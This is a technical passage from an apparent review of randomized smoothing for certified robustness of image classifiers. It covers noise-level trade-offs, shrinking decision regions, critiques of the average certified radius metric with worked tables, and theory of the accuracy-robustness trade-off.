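Using more noise than a radius requires usually lowers clean accuracy and adds little certified accuracy. At radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 certify almost the same share of images, but clean accuracy is 17 points lower with σ = 1.0. On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 does better than σ = 1.0 at every radius in the table, up to the largest it can certify. A σ close to the target radius is a reasonable starting point. It requires f to label about 84% of the noisy copies correctly, compared with nearly 98% when σ is half the radius.

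The table also shows that the gap metric can be misleading on real data. On CIFAR-10, the gap between clean accuracy and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 31 points at σ = 0.25 and 15 at σ = 1.0. The smaller gap makes the noisier classifier look more robust, although its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at this radius are both lower.

The limit on the radius also provides a quick way to check published figures. Cohen and colleagues' summary table for ImageNet lists the best σ and its clean accuracy for each radius. One row gives 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5 and 57% clean accuracy. At their usual settings, σ = 0.5 cannot certify anything beyond 1.91, so the row is probably a misprint. The 19% matches the σ = 1.0 row above, where clean accuracy is about 44%.

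Later training methods certify more pictures at large radii, but they often reduce clean accuracy further. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, CAT-RS, which treats easy and hard pictures differently during training, has 38.5% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, up from 23.7% with Gaussian training, but its clean accuracy falls from 68.7% to 62.3%. On ImageNet with σ = 1.0, it raises certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from Gaussian training's 19.4% to 26.8% and keeps clean accuracy at 43.6%.

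Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution pictures stay recognisable at a higher noise level σ. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four, from 0.5 to 0.125 for example. A σ that works on ImageNet may therefore be far too high for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 × 32.

### With enough noise, the vote is the same everywhere

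The expression for the worst case also limits how much the vote can differ between images. Let p_c(x) be the probability that f gives label c to a noisy copy of x. Moving from x to x′ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_c) by at most the distance divided by σ. Swapping the two images shows that it can't rise by more than that either:

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x)) - \Phi^{-1}(p_c(x'))\right| \le \frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert}{\sigma}$$

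Let D be the largest distance between any two images in a set. Across the set, Φ⁻¹(p_c) varies by at most D/σ for every label c. This holds for any base classifier, including one retrained at each noise level. As σ grows, D/σ goes to zero, so all the images end up with nearly the same vote shares.

For example, if two images are 10 apart and a label gets half the votes on one of them, its share on the other must be between 16% and 84% at σ = 10, and between 46% and 54% at σ = 100.

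If all images have nearly the same vote shares, the smoothed classifier gives them all the same label, unless the leading labels are close to a tie. A tie can arise with a two-class linear classifier. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged at every σ, although both vote shares approach 1/2 as σ grows. At σ = 100, an image at distance 1 from the boundary has p_A = Φ(0.01), or about 0.504. With 100,000 noisy copies, the lower bound on p_A would typically be just under 1/2, and the procedure would abstain. Extreme noise thus leads to one of the two trivial defences, a classifier that always gives the same label or one that always abstains.

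A large enough certified radius can prove that a classifier is useless. If the radius at one image is larger than D, the largest distance between any two images in the set, the certified ball contains the whole set, so g gives every image the same label. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so no two can be further apart than √3072, or about 55.4. A certified radius of 56 would therefore prove that g gives every possible CIFAR-10 image the same label. With N = 100,000, certifying that radius takes a σ of about 14.7.

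This bound hardly matters at the noise levels researchers use. With σ = 1.0 and D = 55.4, it allows the vote to change completely from one image to the next. The accuracy losses in the table occur instead because the noise hides information f needs to classify the images.

Smoothing loses the most accuracy when the threat is an ℓ∞ budget. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so an ℓ2 certificate needs at least that radius to cover the usual leaderboard budget. At radius 1.75, Gaussian training certifies 4.8% of pictures with σ = 0.5 and 9.2% with σ = 1.0. For ImageNet at 4/255, the radius would have to be about 6.1, well beyond the limit of 3.81 at σ = 1.0. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) describes general results of this kind proved by several groups, including one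 showing that certifying high-dimensional images requires so much noise that the classifier becomes trivial.

### Shrinking decision regions

Some classes lose more accuracy than others. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at seven noise levels, using the same σ in training and in smoothing. They averaged the certified radius over correctly classified pictures only, and also over all pictures with errors counted as zero. The second average equals the first multiplied by accuracy, so dividing the second by the first gives the approximate clean accuracy in the fourth column.

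| σ | Mean radius, correct pictures | Mean radius, all pictures | Implied clean accuracy | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 82% | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 75% | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 64% | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 47% | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 35% | 9.8% | 61.2% |
| 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.38 | 27% | 5.4% | 53.2% |
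| 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.32 | 18% | 1.2% | 41.0% |

The mean over correct pictures keeps rising, from 0.34 to 1.80. A paper that reported only this column would appear to show steady progress, even though the final classifier is wrong on about four pictures in five. The mean over all pictures peaks at about 0.5 and then falls to 0.32, because errors lower it. It is still slightly higher at σ = 3.0 than at σ = 0.12, where the classifier is right more than four times as often.

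Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the uneven losses to the shape of the decision regions, the parts of the input space where a classifier gives a particular label. Smoothing replaces the label at each point with the majority label among noisy copies of that point. If a region is enclosed by another class, more of the noisy copies fall outside it as σ grows.

For example, suppose f takes a one-dimensional input and gives label A between −1 and 1 and label B everywhere else. A noisy copy of the midpoint stays inside the interval with probability 2Φ(1/σ) − 1. At σ = 1 this is 68%, so the midpoint keeps label A, but points near the ends switch to B and the region labeled A shrinks to roughly −0.93 to 0.93. Once σ is above 1.48, even the midpoint switches to B, and the smoothed classifier gives label B for every input.

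The effect is much stronger in high dimensions, because Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25, that length is about 14, so a ball-shaped decision region would vanish under smoothing unless its radius were at least about 14. The decision regions of real networks are not balls, and Mohapatra and colleagues also analyse regions that are open on one side, which can shrink without vanishing.

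Training on noisy images reduces the problem but does not necessarily eliminate it. One smoothed network correctly classified 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles at σ = 0.12, and 22% of cats and 68% of ships at σ = 1.0. Mohapatra and colleagues also constructed a two-class data set on a line in which training with noise still leaves one class almost entirely misclassified. With the data scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this happens at σ of about 0.7, which is within the range that researchers use.

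Without noise in training, accuracy collapses at a much lower noise level. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean pictures. Before smoothing, its accuracy ranged from 78% on the worst class to 96% on the best. At σ = 0.5, it had 98% accuracy on one class and 0% on at least eight of the ten, which puts its overall accuracy between about 10% and 20%, close to the constant classifier's 10%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* gives the same explanation: smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly when the base classifier isn't robust to Gaussian noise.

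### Certified balls that contain another class

A valid certificate can also guarantee the wrong behavior. Certified accuracy counts an unchanged answer as a success on the assumption that the true label is the same throughout the certified ball. If the ball is large enough to contain images that belong to another class, the model should change its answer on those images, but the certificate guarantees that it won't.

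Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such pictures invariance-based adversarial examples. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, they change the true label without changing the model's answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argued that defending against ordinary adversarial examples can make a model more vulnerable to invariance-based ones, because the model stops responding to changes that matter for the task.

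Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST digits and asked people to label the altered pictures. One model had a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. It agreed with the human labels on 63% of the pictures that an automated attack had altered within this budget, but on only 12% of the pictures that the researchers had altered by hand. People saw a different digit in most of the hand-altered pictures, while the model still gave the original label, as its certificate guaranteed.

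These results are for an ℓ∞ certificate obtained by another method, so they do not measure how often Gaussian smoothing fails this way. The budget was also unusually large. A change of 0.4 in each of MNIST's 784 pixels has an ℓ2 length of 11.2, and smoothing would need a σ of at least 2.9 to certify that radius with 100,000 samples. Smaller radii can also be unsafe. If erasing nine fully bright pixels turns one digit into another, the change has an ℓ2 length of 3, a radius that smoothing can certify at σ = 1.0.

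Two images with different labels cannot both be correctly classified and certified at radius r if they are less than 2r apart, because their certified balls would overlap and the classifier would have to give two labels to the same point. For any data set, half the distance between the closest differently labelled images is therefore the radius above which certificates begin to conflict with the data. A smaller radius is not necessarily safe, because a test set contains only a few of the images that people would recognise.

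### Ways to reduce the cost

Much recent work tries to keep more clean accuracy at a given radius. One approach runs each noisy copy through a denoiser, usually a diffusion model trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, and then gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because it makes no assumptions about f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier together.

A second approach chooses σ separately for each input, because a single σ is too low for some images and too high for others. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* that an image far from any decision boundary could take more noise and get a larger radius, while an image close to a boundary may be misclassified unless the noise is weak.

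Choosing σ based on the input, however, breaks the standard proof. The proof assumes that the attacked image gets the same σ as the original, but changing the image may also change the σ that the method selects. Alfarra and colleagues repair this by storing earlier inputs with their certified balls and adjusting any new prediction that conflicts with them, so the answer to one query can depend on earlier queries.

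*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids this by smoothing the choice of σ as well. One smoothed classifier selects the noise level from a short list, and another uses that level to classify the image. Each has its own certified radius, and the overall certificate is the smaller of the two. Each classifier gets half of the allowed error probability α. Certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

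Their CIFAR-10 results below use 10,000 noisy copies, so the largest radius is about 3.2σ. All rows use a diffusion denoiser. Multiscale is an earlier method with input-dependent noise, and both it and Dual choose between σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.25 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 19.5% | 0% |
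| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Dual | 70.5% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

Clean accuracy with denoising is about 5 points higher than with the plain Gaussian training above at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, but 3.5 points lower at σ = 1.0. On ImageNet the gains are larger, with clean accuracy rising from 57.2% to 74.4% at σ = 0.5 and from 43.6% to 56.0% at σ = 1.0. Denoising does not account for all of the gain, because the classifiers differ too. Sun, Mao and Vechev used a 305-million-parameter transformer on ImageNet, whereas Cohen and colleagues used the much smaller ResNet-50.

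Input-dependent noise looks best when compared with a fixed σ of 1.0. On CIFAR-10, Dual's clean accuracy is 22 points higher, and it certifies more images at every radius in the table. Compared with a fixed σ of 0.5, Dual has lower clean accuracy and certifies fewer images at radii 0.5 and 1.25. Its only advantage is that it can certify beyond radius 1.6. The same holds on ImageNet up to radius 1.5. Someone who needs only moderate radii may therefore do better with one well-chosen noise level.

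The comparison with Multiscale also depends on clean accuracy. The abstract reports a relative improvement of 15.6%, or 6.1 percentage points, at radius 0.5, but does not mention that Dual's clean accuracy is 6.0 points lower than Multiscale's. The trade-off is better on ImageNet, where Dual's clean accuracy is one point lower (74.0% against 75.0%) and its accuracy at radius 1.0 is 7 points higher (48.0% against 41.0%). At radius 2.0, however, Dual is behind, with 17.0% against 25.2%.

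*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with an analytic approximation and reports certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. One of its tables compares certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 3.0 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. The table has no column for radius zero, so readers cannot tell from it how much clean accuracy was lost to obtain each certificate.

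Ettedgui and colleagues argue that the standard certificate wastes information because it uses the same noise for classifying and for probing the decision boundary. They propose probing with several noise distributions while leaving the smoothed classifier unchanged. This increases the proven radius without affecting clean accuracy. They tested uniform instead of Gaussian noise and found signs that the standard certificate was too small for nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. Their general method can come arbitrarily close to the true radius, but the number of noise distributions in the proof grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

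## Why the average certified radius misleads

Certified accuracy has a separate value at every radius, and researchers often want a single number to rank methods by. The usual choice is the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over a test set, with wrongly classified inputs counted as zero:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here T is the number of test inputs, g is the smoothed classifier and R(xᵢ) is the certified radius at input xᵢ.

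ACR is also the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, because a correctly classified image with radius R counts towards certified accuracy at every radius from 0 to R. Curves with different shapes can have the same area. A classifier that gets every image right and certifies each one up to radius 0.38 has an ACR of 0.38. A classifier that certifies 10% of the images up to radius 3.8 and gets the rest wrong has the same ACR, and a constant classifier can do this when there are ten balanced classes.

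*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al., ICML 2025) argues that researchers should stop using ACR.

### A constant classifier can reach any score

Their theorem is that for any target score M, a constant classifier has an ACR above M if the certification uses enough noisy copies. The proof is short:

1. With K classes, the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the test set. Let the base classifier always give that label.
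2. All N noisy copies of any image then get the same label, so its certified radius is the largest that N copies allow, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).
3. The label is right on at least 1/K of the images, so the ACR is at least (σ/K)Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).
4. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and this expression grows without limit. It exceeds M once N > ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ).

The proof in the paper prints the last ratio upside down, but the theorem still holds.

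On ten balanced classes with σ = 1.0 and the usual settings of N = 100,000 noisy copies per image and α = 0.001, a constant classifier has an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.38. A CIFAR-10 network with plain Gaussian training has an ACR of 0.534 at the same settings. The constant classifier would need about 150 million noisy copies per image to match that.

Raising σ increases the score with much less computation, because noise has no effect on a classifier that ignores its input. At σ = 2.25, the constant classifier scores 0.86 with only 100,000 copies, higher than any CIFAR-10 result in the paper. Comparing methods at a fixed σ prevents this.

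Unbalanced classes make the problem worse. When 95% of files are harmless, as in the earlier malware example, a smoothed filter that labels every file harmless has an ACR of 3.62 at σ = 1.0, close to the maximum of 3.81.

### The ranking can change with the number of copies

Sun and colleagues illustrate the theorem with σ = 1, α = 0.001 and two equally common classes. They compare a constant classifier with one that correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input. Here p_A stands for the probability of the correct label, so the second classifier has p_A = 0.9. The last row of the table extends their calculation to the usual number of copies.

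| Noisy copies N | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The constant classifier has the higher ACR at 50 and 200 copies, but the lower one at 100. Its radius on the half of the inputs it gets right keeps growing with N, while the other classifier's radius can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. The constant classifier's ACR is above that limit from about 1,330 copies.

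Yet the second classifier is better. It labels every clean input correctly, and at N = 100,000 it has 100% certified accuracy up to radius 1.26. The constant classifier mislabels half of the inputs even without an attack.

In practice, researchers do vary N because certification is slow, and ACRs measured with different numbers of copies are not comparable.

### Easy inputs count for more

ACR also distorts comparisons between real networks, because the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) rises more steeply as p_A approaches 1. Just above p_A = 0.5, the slope is about 2.5σ, so one more percentage point of p_A adds 0.025σ to the radius. The slope is about 38σ at 0.99, 297σ at 0.999, and 3,600σ at the highest lower bound on p_A that 100,000 copies can give.

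At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0, which makes an already robust prediction a little more robust. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 adds the same amount, about 0.7, but turns a wrong prediction into a correct one. An image with p_A below 0.5 adds nothing to ACR, so raising its p_A has no effect on ACR until it passes 0.5.

Sun and colleagues call images with p_A above 0.5 easy and the others hard. They warn that a face recognition model could have a high ACR and still fail consistently on some difficult faces.

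Networks from published training methods showed signs of this bias. On CIFAR-10, these networks had more images with p_A near 0 and more with p_A near 1 than networks with plain Gaussian training. Between 20% and 50% of the images had a p_A below 0.5.

The average size of the gradient indicates how strongly each kind of image influences the network's parameters. At σ = 0.5, the average for easy images was 0.45 times that for hard ones in the Gaussian-trained network. For CAT-RS, which had the highest ACR of the methods measured, the ratio was 4.28.

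The other three methods had ratios between 0.78 and 1.00, and the ratio did not rise steadily with ACR. Consistency penalises predictions that vary between noisy copies of an image, while SmoothAdv trains on attacked noisy images. Consistency had a higher ACR than SmoothAdv (0.72 against 0.68) but a lower ratio. The gradients are evidence of a general shift towards easy images, but they do not explain the ranking of the methods.

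### How much researchers relied on it

Sun and colleagues surveyed papers at four leading machine learning conferences from 2020 to 2024 to find out how common ACR was. They included only general-purpose smoothing methods that use Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure, which left 13 papers. Ten of these customised the model and claimed state-of-the-art results, and eight of those ten used ACR.

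Sun and colleagues classify seven of those eight as basing the claim on ACR alone, meaning that certified accuracy did not improve at every radius. The other three of the ten did improve it at every radius, so researchers could meet this stricter standard.

### Raising the score by concentrating on easy images

If ACR mostly measures performance on easy images, a method that deliberately concentrates on them should score well. Sun and colleagues tested this by making three changes to plain Gaussian training:

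- **Discarding hard images.** After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, they estimated p_A for every training image and removed those below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. This left 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0. The number of training steps stayed the same.
- **Reweighting the rest.** Every ten passes, they estimated each image's certified radius from 16 noisy copies and showed the network images with larger radii more often.
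- **Choosing the noise adversarially.** For each random noise sample, a PGD attack looked for noise of the same length that would make the network misclassify the image. If the original sample already caused an error, they kept it. The change therefore affects mainly easy images, for which random noise rarely causes an error.

Certification still used ordinary Gaussian noise, so the guarantees remain valid. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 1.0.

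| Training method | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 24.9% | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| All three changes | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 25.6% | 20.6% | 16.1% |

ACR rose by 58% while clean accuracy fell by 9.5 points. Compared with Gaussian training, the modified network loses about 0.02 of the area under the curve below radius 0.5, gains about 0.21 between radii 0.5 and 2.5, and gains another 0.12 beyond 2.5. It certifies at most 16.1% of the images beyond 2.5, so more than a third of the improvement in ACR comes from less than a sixth of the test set.

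The modified method had the highest ACR at all three noise levels, but its lead over CAT-RS is convincing only at σ = 1.0. At σ = 0.25, it scored 0.564 against 0.562 for CAT-RS but averaged 0.561 over three runs, so the two are effectively tied. At σ = 0.5, it scored 0.760 against 0.757 and averaged 0.759 over three runs. At σ = 1.0, it averaged 0.843, well above CAT-RS's 0.815. Even a tie is evidence against ACR, because a method that discards part of its training data should not match the result of years of work on robustness.

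#### Which changes mattered

An ablation study, which tests the components separately and in combination, gave these results at σ = 1.0:

| Changes to Gaussian training | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 51.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Discarding | 0.665 | 46.8% | 28.7% | 12.6% |
| Reweighting | 0.695 | 49.9% | 29.8% | 13.6% |
| Adversarial noise | 0.690 | 47.3% | 27.1% | 13.6% |
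| Discarding and reweighting | 0.736 | 48.8% | 31.4% | 15.2% |
| Discarding and adversarial noise | 0.771 | 47.0% | 30.9% | 17.0% |
| Reweighting and adversarial noise | 0.818 | 39.7% | 29.9% | 20.1% |
| All three | 0.844 | 42.0% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

Each of the three changes raises ACR on its own, and adding another raises it further. But the best choice for a particular radius may have a much lower ACR. At radius 1.0, discarding and reweighting alone certify 31.4% of images, compared with 31.1% for all three changes. Clean accuracy is also 6.8 points higher with just those two, but ACR is only 0.736.

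The ablation also shows that discarding hard images to concentrate on easy ones does not always lower clean accuracy much. At σ = 0.25, clean accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 81.2%, and certified accuracy rose at all the other radii listed. Most of the loss in clean accuracy at that noise level came from the adversarial noise.

#### The ImageNet results

On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues left out the reweighting to save time. They then calculated how much of the best earlier method's advantage over Gaussian training they had reproduced. At σ = 0.5, Gaussian training scored 0.733, the best earlier method 0.846 and theirs 0.842, so they had reproduced 0.109/0.113, or 96.5%, of the advantage. The share was 94.6% at σ = 0.25 and 85.2% at σ = 1.0.

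Favouring easy images can reproduce a gain in ACR, but the earlier methods did not necessarily achieve it that way. At σ = 1.0 on ImageNet, the higher ACR of CAT-RS reflects a better classifier. CAT-RS raised ACR from 0.875 to 1.071 with the same clean accuracy as Gaussian training and higher certified accuracy at every other reported radius.

### Progress at large radii

Sun and colleagues concede that the field has made real progress, because certified accuracy at large radii did rise. The constant classifier, which ignores its input, provides a baseline for judging that rise. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it has 10% certified accuracy at radius 2.0. The Gaussian-trained network does worse, at 6.0%, while CAT-RS reaches 19.3% and the modified method 20.6%.

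These methods are a substantial improvement for someone who must withstand perturbations of that size. If attacks are small or rare, Gaussian training at the same σ may still be better, since it has higher clean accuracy and certifies more images at radius 0.25.

### Two replacements for the single score

When the number of copies and α are fixed, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ separately for each one. This answers a practical question: if a user needs protection up to radius r, how accurate can the method be? Taking the best of the three noise levels in their CIFAR-10 results gives:

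| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |
| All three changes | 76.6% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| Constant classifier | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The method built to exploit ACR also leads here at every radius above zero, so the replacement does not overturn the ranking. Unlike ACR, however, it shows the loss of clean accuracy and the weakness of Gaussian training at radius 2.0.

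However, a row can combine results from several networks. In the third row, the 76.6% comes from the network with σ = 0.25 and the 20.6% from the one with σ = 1.0, which has a clean accuracy of 42.0%. No single network achieves both. Each certified accuracy therefore needs the same network's clean accuracy next to it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) gives the clean accuracy in brackets. Its CIFAR-10 entry at radius 1.0 is 46.6% certified accuracy with 75.2% clean accuracy.

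The second replacement, for when the number of copies may vary, is the distribution of p_A. For each probability p from 0.5 to 1, it gives the share of test images on which p_A is at least p. The share at p = 0.5 is approximately clean accuracy, and the shares at higher p correspond to certified accuracy at larger radii.

A reader can use this distribution to calculate certified accuracy for a different number of copies without running the network again. Suppose a small device can process only 100 copies, with α = 0.01, and the user wants radius 0.5 at σ = 1.0. The formula requires a lower bound of Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, and with so few copies an image typically needs a p_A of at least 0.81 to reach it. The expected certified accuracy is the share of images that meet this threshold, which is 31.6% in the modified network, compared with 36.5% certified accuracy with 100,000 copies. A reader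 can also reverse the calculation to recover the distribution from a published curve of certified accuracy, if the curve came from a large number of copies.

Sun and colleagues count one model as better than another only if its share is higher at every p from 0.5 to 1. This rule leaves many pairs unranked. At all three noise levels, Gaussian training had the highest share from p = 0.5 to about 0.65, so none of the newer methods counts as better than it. At σ = 1.0, Gaussian training does not rank above the constant classifier, which has the higher share when p is close to 1. The rule keeps a trivial defence from ranking first, but anyone choosing between two models will often still have to decide which radius matters.

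### Papers since mid-2025

Several later papers report results by radius, including Sun and colleagues' *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025) and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses the error rate at a given radius, which is one minus certified accuracy. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, an alternative network design, uses certified accuracy at a chosen threshold.

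ACR is still in use, though. Hedayatnia and colleagues describe it as a measure of overall robustness and claim a state-of-the-art score of 2.886 on MNIST at σ = 1.0. They used 10,000 noisy copies, so their score is not comparable with scores computed from 100,000. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats ACR and certified accuracy as the two important quantities in its theory of how results change with fewer samples.

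The average certified radius also appears under other names. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which certifies numerical predictions instead of labels, offers two ways to choose σ for each method, one of which maximises the area under the certified accuracy curve. That area is the average certified radius, but the paper uses the abbreviation ACR for certified accuracy. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) claims higher certified accuracy "on average" for a group of networks that vote together. If such an average runs over evenly spaced radii, it is proportional to an estimate of the same area.

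The median certified radius has the same problem as the mean. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports median certified radii of 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 for one model and data set at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. These are all 1.826σ, the largest radius that the paper's 200 noisy copies can certify at α = 0.001. The median therefore reflects the number of copies and the noise level. A constant classifier would have the same median on any data set where its label is right more than half the time. The paper also reports 100% certified accuracy at radius 0.15 for all three noise levels, which a constant classifier could match only if every test input belonged to the same class.

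## How much clean accuracy robustness has to cost

Defences that raise robust accuracy usually lower clean accuracy, and papers often treat the loss as unavoidable. It is unavoidable if no classifier could be both accurate and robust on the task. If such a classifier exists but training fails to find it, a better method, a larger network or more data might reduce the loss. Theorists have constructed data sets on which no such classifier exists. For common image data sets one probably does exist, but researchers are still far from training it.

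### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known example of an unavoidable trade-off comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers, called features:

- The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- The other d features are independent Gaussian variables with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

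Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of any one weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier therefore needs the weak features to get much above 95% accuracy.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η (0.06 here) can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This moves their mean from ηy to −ηy, so they have the same distribution as the weak features of the other class, and averaging them now gives the wrong class 99.87% of the time. This budget is far too small to change the sign of x₁.

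The proof covers every possible classifier, not only the average. Let w be the class the weak features point to. Without an attack, w = y, and under this attack, w = −y.

1. Let a be the probability that the classifier's answer differs from w when x₁ agrees with w, and b the same probability when x₁ disagrees with w.
2. Without an attack, an answer that differs from w is wrong, and x₁ agrees with w with probability p. The clean error is therefore δ = pa + (1 − p)b.
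3. Under attack, an answer that differs from w is right, and x₁ agrees with w with probability 1 − p. The accuracy is therefore (1 − p)a + pb.
4. Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives p²a/(1 − p) + pb. Because p is at least 1/2, this is at least as large as the accuracy in step 3.

Robust accuracy R therefore satisfies

$$R \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

At p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has an error δ of at most 1%, so its robust accuracy is at most 19 × 1% = 19%. If its clean accuracy is at least 96%, its robust accuracy is at most 19 × 4% = 76%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

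In this example, moving from the accurate classifier to the robust one lowers clean accuracy by only about 5 points and raises robust accuracy by about 95 points. The example therefore doesn't justify a defence that loses 30 points of clean accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that ordinary training can fail to find the robust classifier. For p up to 0.975 and η of at least 4/√d, a linear classifier trained on the ordinary loss has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Training the same kind of classifier on the worst-case loss makes it rely only on x₁.

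### What the construction assumes

The result holds only if the reliable feature, x₁, is sometimes wrong, because if p were 1, x₁ alone would give a perfect and robust classifier. It also requires a perturbation budget of at least 2η, which is enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. More training data would not remove the tradeoff, because it comes from the data distribution itself.

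The definition of robustness also matters, because it requires the classifier to keep the original label after the attack even though the altered input now looks much more like the other class. With the numbers above, the weak features of a typical altered input favour the other label by odds of e¹⁸, or about 66 million to 1, while x₁ favours the original label by only 19 to 1. Someone who saw this input without knowing about the attack would be right to choose the other label.

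Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 92.20% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at each ℓ∞ budget below. They also compared two forms of adversarial training, one using only altered images and the other using an equal mix of altered and original images.

| Budget | Clean, altered only | Robust, altered only | Clean, equal mix | Robust, equal mix |
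|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

At 8/255, the mix recovers 5 points of clean accuracy and loses 4 points of robust accuracy. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 29.45% to 95.05% without reducing clean accuracy, which was 99.36%, compared with 99.31% for ordinary training. The loss of clean accuracy therefore varies with the task and the budget, but these experiments don't establish whether the CIFAR-10 losses were unavoidable.

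### How TRADES sets the exchange rate

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary (within ε) for an attacker to change the answer. If C is clean accuracy and R is robust accuracy, natural error is 1 − C and boundary error is C − R.

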